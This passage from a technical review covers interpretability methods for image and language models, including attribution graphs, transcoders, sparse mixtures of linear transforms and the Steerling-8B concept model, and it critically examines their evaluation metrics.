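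Across the graphs for 20 image-stream targets, the share of attribution from text sources fell from 90 percent in the first of the four steps to 5 percent in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it. If Stable Diffusion behaves similarly, DAAM's sum gives equal weight to late steps in which the words hardly affect the picture. In another model, SD3.5-medium, the text share fell only to 36 percent.

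### Correcting a white stop sign

FLUX often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph for the red feature, text features for typically red things outweigh those for the requested colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature together with three of these text features, and compared the result with three other ways of choosing what to suppress alongside the red feature. They used eight prompts with 30 starting noises each, and an annotator labelled the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

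| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With the three that stand out most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. The graph's choice destroyed fewer objects, but that difference shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. The team had also already seen the graph's choice succeed on three of the eight prompts.

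The evidence from FLUX.1[dev], a version that takes 50 steps, is stronger. Among pictures that the vision-language model first judged red, choosing features with the graph produced the requested colour in 82 percent and destroyed the object in 7 percent, compared with 63 and 31 percent for co-activation. On the original model, however, the graph-based choice destroyed a "blue strawberry" with all 30 starting noises, perhaps because a strawberry is hard to recognise without the features for red things.

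### What a successful edit proves

The colour edits multiplied each feature's activation by −80. In the stop-sign example, switching off the source that contributes 8 would lower the target by 8, but multiplying its activation by −80 would lower the target by 648. No prompt can produce a negative activation, because a ReLU never outputs one. A feature with a negligible role in normal use could still change the picture when its activation is multiplied by −80.

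In the test of the 86 graphs, Mazur and colleagues switched features off at their natural strength, but they measured the effect on other features, not on the picture. Switching off the stop sign's red sources and looking at the finished image would test whether the picture depends on them. If the sign turned white, the sources would be necessary for the red. If it stayed red, the result would be harder to interpret, because other features might have compensated.

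A control with unrelated features at the same strength also helps show whether an effect is specific. Suppressing a feature for reflections at −30 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures and left the water or mirror intact in 38 of those. Suppressing two features from the same layer that ranked far lower in the graph changed none of the 85. This is good evidence that the effect is specific, unless the control features were also much less active, because the same multiplier would then have changed them less.

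Image quality limits how strongly features can be changed. To move a red object from left to right, the team amplified a "right" feature and inverted a "left" one. At strength 3, the composition stayed the same in nearly every picture. At 10, the object moved in 85 percent of pictures, and at 30, most pictures were unrecognizable. A success rate at one strength is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of ruined pictures.

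The measured success rate also depends on who judges the pictures. When the team suppressed features related to baseball but not the bat, annotators found that 87.5 percent of pictures showed a bat-shaped object that was no longer a baseball bat. The vision-language model put the figure at only 37.5 percent, because it still labeled many of the sticks as bats.

An edit can also work without showing that the feature's label is accurate. On prompts asking for five objects, the unedited model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the features labelled "three", "four", "five" and "seven" gave averages of 4.3, 5.5, 6.4 and 8.1. The averages rose in the same order as the labels, but amplifying the "five" feature moved the count further from five.

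### Concepts that a generator leaves out

A generator's internal features reveal little about what it fails to draw. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead compared generated images with real ones in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the four generators they studied, and had each generator draw a picture for every caption. They then passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network, and trained an SAE with 32,000 features on its activations.

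For each feature $k$, they compare the average activation $\xi_k$ on generated images $x'$ and real images $x$:

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb E[\xi_k(x')]-\mathbb E[\xi_k(x)]\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no difference. They call a concept suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood textures and dark shadows under animals. Only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those for 2.1, and at 0.41 and 0.46 with those for the other two models. Some gaps therefore probably come from the shared training data and others from the individual model.

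The thresholds are hard to interpret. By the formula, $\delta$ falls below 0.1 only if the average activation drops by more than 2.2. A concept with activation 10 in one real image out of 100 has an average of 0.1, so a generator that never drew it would still score 0.475. Yet Bohacek and colleagues report the largest mismatches for rare concepts, and their histograms include negative values, although $\sigma$ is always positive. They probably plotted a differently scaled quantity, so the ranking of concepts is safer to use than the cutoffs.

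A gap can also have a cause outside the generator. If a caption doesn't mention the bird feeder in the photograph, the generated image may lack one because the prompt didn't include it. DINOv2 may also respond less to a generated bird feeder than to a real one. Prompting each model for a bird feeder and having people count the images that contain one would distinguish these explanations from an inability to draw it.

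## Tracing how a language model produces text

A language model's choice of a single token is a classification, so any method for explaining a class score applies to it. A long answer is harder to explain because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. If the model works through a problem in writing, its final answer may depend almost entirely on sentences it wrote earlier.

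### Attribution over a whole answer

The usual approach scores each output token against the prompt and adds up the scores. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) object that this ignores any influence that passes through text the model has already generated.

Suppose a prompt says that Anna has 3 boxes, that each holds 4 pens, and that she gives 2 pens away. The model writes three sentences, and an ordinary attribution method gives these shares for each of them:

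| Generated sentence | 3 boxes | 4 pens each | 2 given away | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| "The answer is 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The usual approach uses only the prompt columns of the last row. It attributes the answer only to the 2 pens given away, although the answer also depends on the boxes and their contents.

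Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, treats the table as a graph and passes the shares back along it. The second sentence owes 0.6 to the first, which splits evenly between the boxes and the pens in each, so its totals are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The answer takes 0.9 of these totals and adds its own direct 0.1, which gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46. If $A$ is the table written as a square matrix, with a row of zeros for every prompt sentence, the totals are

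$$Y=A(I-A)^{-1}=A+A^2+A^3+\dots$$

The term $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and $A^3$ covers influence through two. Walker and Ewetz also give a formula for a single sentence, but as written it stops after $A^2$, so it would give the boxes no credit here.

They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On math problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the fraction of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE raised coverage by 40 percent on average and by 134 percent at most. The average gain was 84 and 90 percent for two methods that replace sentences and observe the output, but only 4 percent for integrated gradients. Even the best combination covered 64 percent of the necessary sentences.

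CAGE also won all 80 of the main deletion tests. Removing sentences in the order it gave lowered the probability of the original output faster, with an area under the curve 11 percent smaller on two reading tasks and 16 percent smaller on the math problems.

CAGE rescales every row to sum to one, so the shares don't measure the absolute amount of influence. If a model answers from memory and the prompt hardly matters, the raw scores are all small, but CAGE scales them up to the same total. It also sets negative scores to zero, because passing them through the graph makes the totals unstable. A sentence that made the answer less likely therefore gets a score of zero. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

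### Keeping the same amount of text in a faithfulness test

Deleting whole words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers therefore use a softer test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how much the model's predictions change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a bias in this test. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it can do better without identifying the important words more accurately.

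For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for three words keep 1.8 words on average. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.16, which rank the words identically but keep only 1.22. Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

In the example, $\alpha=2$ turns the first set into the second, so the two would get the same result. The test then runs at many values of $\pi$. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output.

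They also propose running the test in two ways. The first lets the model recompute its attention weights after words are removed, so the result includes the model's adjustment to the missing words. The second fixes the weights at their original values, so it measures what the words contributed under the original attention. Methods for examining the model's internals often fix attention this way too.

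### Imitating a layer instead of reconstructing its output

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and small fully connected networks called MLPs, which process each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, called the *residual stream*. A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP's output may show that a "Paris" feature is active, but not what in the MLP's input activated it.

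Transcoders, which Mazur and colleagues used on an image generator, come from research on language models. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input $x$, so its features show this connection. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-W_{\text{dec}}z-b_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ holds the feature activations and the last term keeps most of them at zero.

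In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly an input activates the feature, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the output. For example, a feature might respond to "capital" together with "France" and add "Paris". Such a feature describes a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder's feature describes only the result.

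*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers who study MLP outputs switch to transcoders. The only disadvantage it names is that a transcoder has to imitate a particular component, while an autoencoder can work directly on the residual stream. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two on a model whose MLP outputs are sparse sums of known vectors, so the correct dictionary was known. The transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration, even though its task is harder because it has to predict the MLP's output without receiving it as input.

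*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that they largely duplicate single units of the original MLP. A transcoder can therefore outperform an autoencoder without finding new structure. The paper's experiments also show that naming features after the input that activates them most strongly can usually give the wrong name. The researchers selected features that detect particular word pairs, using two kinds of transcoder that did this equally well. The selected feature's top input contained the right pair in only 2.6 percent of cases for one kind and 21.7 percent for the other.

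### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model made of features. The version that Anthropic developed in 2025 uses *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can add to the output of their own layer's MLP and of every later one. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives the basic definition: the transcoder reconstructs each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all preceding layers. In symbols,

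$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{k\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,z^{k},$$

where $z^k$ holds the feature activations of layer $k$. With ordinary transcoders, the information "France" might need a new feature in each layer it passes through. Here a single feature can supply it to all of them, which makes the graph shorter.

This requires a separate decoder for every pair of layers, so an 18-layer model needs 18 encoders and 171 decoders. Barez and colleagues report that training a set for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model took about 3,800 hours of computation on H100 graphics processors.

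The replacement model is a rough imitation. On an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's for only about 50 percent of prompts. If mismatches were independent, it would reproduce a ten-token passage about once in a thousand attempts. Researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt, with fixed attention weights and the transcoders' errors added back, as Mazur and colleagues did for each picture. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple sum:

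$$A_{s\to t}=z_s\sum_{l} e_t^{\top}J_l\,d_s^{\,l}$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s^{\,l}$ is what it adds at layer $l$ per unit of activation, $J_l$ carries this addition through the fixed network to the target's position, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a "France" feature with activation 4 might reach a "Paris" feature through three layers, with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its total influence would be 4 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 4. The scalar target at the end of the graph is usually the score of one output token, so each graph covers one step of generating the text.

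In March 2025, Anthropic published an investigation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, works internally, on its Transformer Circuits Thread. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report that the investigation's transcoder features formed a lookup table for addition, with entries such as "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". This feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. For 26 + 39, the path to the last digit would run through it. The model can therefore get the last digit right without working through written addition step by step.

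Because the attention weights are fixed, such a graph can show that information about France moved to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "France". Intervening on the real model may also change the attention weights, which the graph doesn't predict. One remedy is to simplify attention. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens, which reduced the number of intermediate components in its attribution graphs.

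### Operations as the unit of explanation

The lookup table for addition may reflect how transcoders work more than how the model adds. Lindsey and colleagues cite other research suggesting that language models arrange numbers in geometric patterns, which would let a simple transformation perform arithmetic. Each transcoder feature can only add a fixed vector, so a transcoder has to break such a transformation into many special cases.

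Their alternative, a *sparse mixture of linear transforms* (MOLT), also learns to imitate an MLP, but its units are matrices:

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x$$

The function $\phi$ is a gate that is zero for most transforms on any given input. When it is nonzero, the matrix $U_tV_t$ transforms the activation $x$. The result depends on $x$, unlike that of a transcoder feature, which always adds the same direction.

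Barez and colleagues give clock arithmetic as an example, in which a single rotation can represent an addition. Place the hour $h$ on a circle at the angle $30h$ degrees, so that each hour is the point $(\cos 30h^\circ,\ \sin 30h^\circ)$. Adding 3 hours is then a rotation by 90 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.50\\0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.87\\0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

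This matrix takes 2 o'clock to 5 o'clock, and 11 o'clock, at (0.87, −0.50), to 2 o'clock, at (0.50, 0.87). A lookup table needs 12 entries to add 3 to every hour and 144 to add every pair of hours, while 12 rotations cover all 144 pairs.

Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On the 18-layer model, they also compared Jacobians, which show whether a replacement responds to small changes in its input as the original MLP does. The MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the original's. The transcoders' Jacobians became less similar as the transcoders grew, even though a larger transcoder usually predicts the outputs better. The networks that forecast convection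 in an earlier section also had accurate outputs but wrong derivatives.

However, comparing the two at equal numbers of active units gives MOLTs an advantage. An active transcoder feature responds to one direction and adds another, so a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank 50 at most. A single transform in these experiments had a rank between 32 and 512, so it can act on dozens or hundreds of directions at once. This makes a transform much more complicated to interpret than a transcoder feature.

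Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell when a transform was active, for example on Spanish text or at full stops, but often couldn't tell what it did. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. The researchers call the work preliminary and recommend using MOLTs together with autoencoders, which supply the features that the transforms connect.

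### A language model built to be interpretable

All of these methods analyse models that were not trained to be explainable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues instead built explanations into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They require a faithful attribution to meet two conditions.

The first is *agreement*. The attribution has to predict what an intervention will do to the output. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in a token's score and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the attribution implies, then

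$$\lvert\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}\rvert\le\xi$$

for some stated tolerance $\xi$. Gradient times input failed this condition in the first section, where it gave an input no credit although removing that input would have lowered the output from 1 to 0.

The second condition is *validity*, which requires the intervention to create a state that occurred in training or that the model was explicitly trained to handle. Replacing a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens, as Walker and Ewetz did in their deletion tests, generally doesn't meet this condition, so the output may change because the input is strange.

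To meet the validity condition for input tokens, Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B as a text diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Because the model has seen masks in every position, a mask is a natural way to represent a missing word. For attribution, they use integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from mask to word but not on the mixtures between them, although they describe the path as one it was trained on. Masking one word and measuring the change would meet the condition more directly.

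For concepts, they insert a module just before the model computes its token scores. The module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \ell_y=W_y\cdot(\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon)$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 named concepts. An automatic system labelled the training text with these concepts before the model was trained. The second part, $\hat u$, is a sum over three times as many unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The model computes the score $\ell_y$ of token $y$ with that token's weight vector $W_y$, and the score is linear in all three parts.

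The word "goal" might have a score of 4.5, with 3.0 from "football", −0.5 from "finance", 1.5 from the unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "football" and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by 3.0, so the attribution meets the agreement condition with no error.

The three parts add up to $h$ exactly because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. This would hold for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones, so the explanation is useful only if the remainder is small and the names are right. Madsen and colleagues add training terms for both. They report that after a second stage of training, which followed pretraining, concepts supply 87.6 percent of the score, measured by absolute size. But this figure includes unnamed concepts. In the "goal" example, all the concepts together supply 89 percent, and the named ones supply 56 percent.

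A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept could still carry information that isn't reflected in its name. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for it.

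### What the built-in explanations cost

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 percent for six open models of similar size. Madsen and colleagues call it competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. The models also differ in training data and design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on the scores.

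A better test is their series of smaller models, trained with and without the module. For ordinary language models, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it, where $C$ is the amount of computation. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset and not a growing penalty, but the offset is in the exponents of these scaling laws, so the difference in loss is not constant. On these figures, it should shrink as models grow.

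Part of this trend comes from the smallest models, where the module makes up most of the parameters (about 89 percent in a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 4 percent in Steerling-8B). Comparing against a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the module, would directly measure how much the module reduces performance.

The two goals can also conflict during training. Masks provide the baseline for attribution, but as the share of masked tokens rose towards 80 percent during pretraining, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second stage of training, with a more even mix of masking levels and better data, raised the score from about 30 to 46 percent.

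The researchers also intended the concepts to let users steer the text by adding a concept's direction to the activations. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added them. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. Training the model to respond to them raised its steering score, which combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text, from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Before this additional training, naming the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16.

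### How researchers evaluate explanations of language models

Barez and colleagues find that the field has no common standard of evaluation. Researchers judge autoencoders by reconstruction error, graphs by how well they recover a behaviour, and steering by how much the text changes, even when they propose all three for the same purpose. Many papers report only selected examples or leave out simple baselines, such as random directions. Barez and colleagues propose five measurements for every method:

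- **Attribution faithfulness** compares the importance given to a component with the effect of changing it.
- **Completeness** is the share of the behaviour that the identified components account for.
- **Stability** is how little the result changes with a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- **Causal validity** covers whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether changing them leaves other behaviours alone.
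- **Human interpretability** is how much better people predict the model's behaviour, or repair its errors, when they have the explanation.

The last of these measurements requires experiments with people, which are expensive. A method can do well on one measurement and badly on another. An attribution graph for "Paris" could correctly predict the effect of every intervention and still change completely when the prompt asks for "France's capital city". Barez and colleagues note that researchers rarely identify a set of components that is small, necessary and sufficient, and that the components they identify typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

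Shared benchmarks help, but their scores can be hard to interpret. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests how well a method finds the internal components behind a behaviour, such as choosing the right name in a sentence. It keeps the $k$ components that the method ranks highest and replaces the rest with their activations on a contrasting prompt. If $L_k$ is the resulting difference in score between the right and the wrong answer, the measure of faithfulness is

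$$\frac{L_k-L_0}{L_{\text{all}}-L_0},$$

where $L_0$ and $L_{\text{all}}$ are the differences with no components and with all components kept. The benchmark averages this over different values of $k$.

The method in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking by gradient descent. At each training step, it picks a random $k$, mostly replaces the components outside the current top $k$, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. It leads the benchmark with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

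However, a selection that reproduced the full model's behaviour at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because the selection leaves out components that work against that answer. The selection is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it does not accurately describe how the full model combines the components that support the answer with those that oppose it.

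Arora and colleagues criticise the measure for this reason and because large selections dominate the average. Half the weight goes to selections that keep more than half of the components, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 there. They propose a second measure, which counts how often the model still ranks the right answer higher and gives much more weight to small selections.
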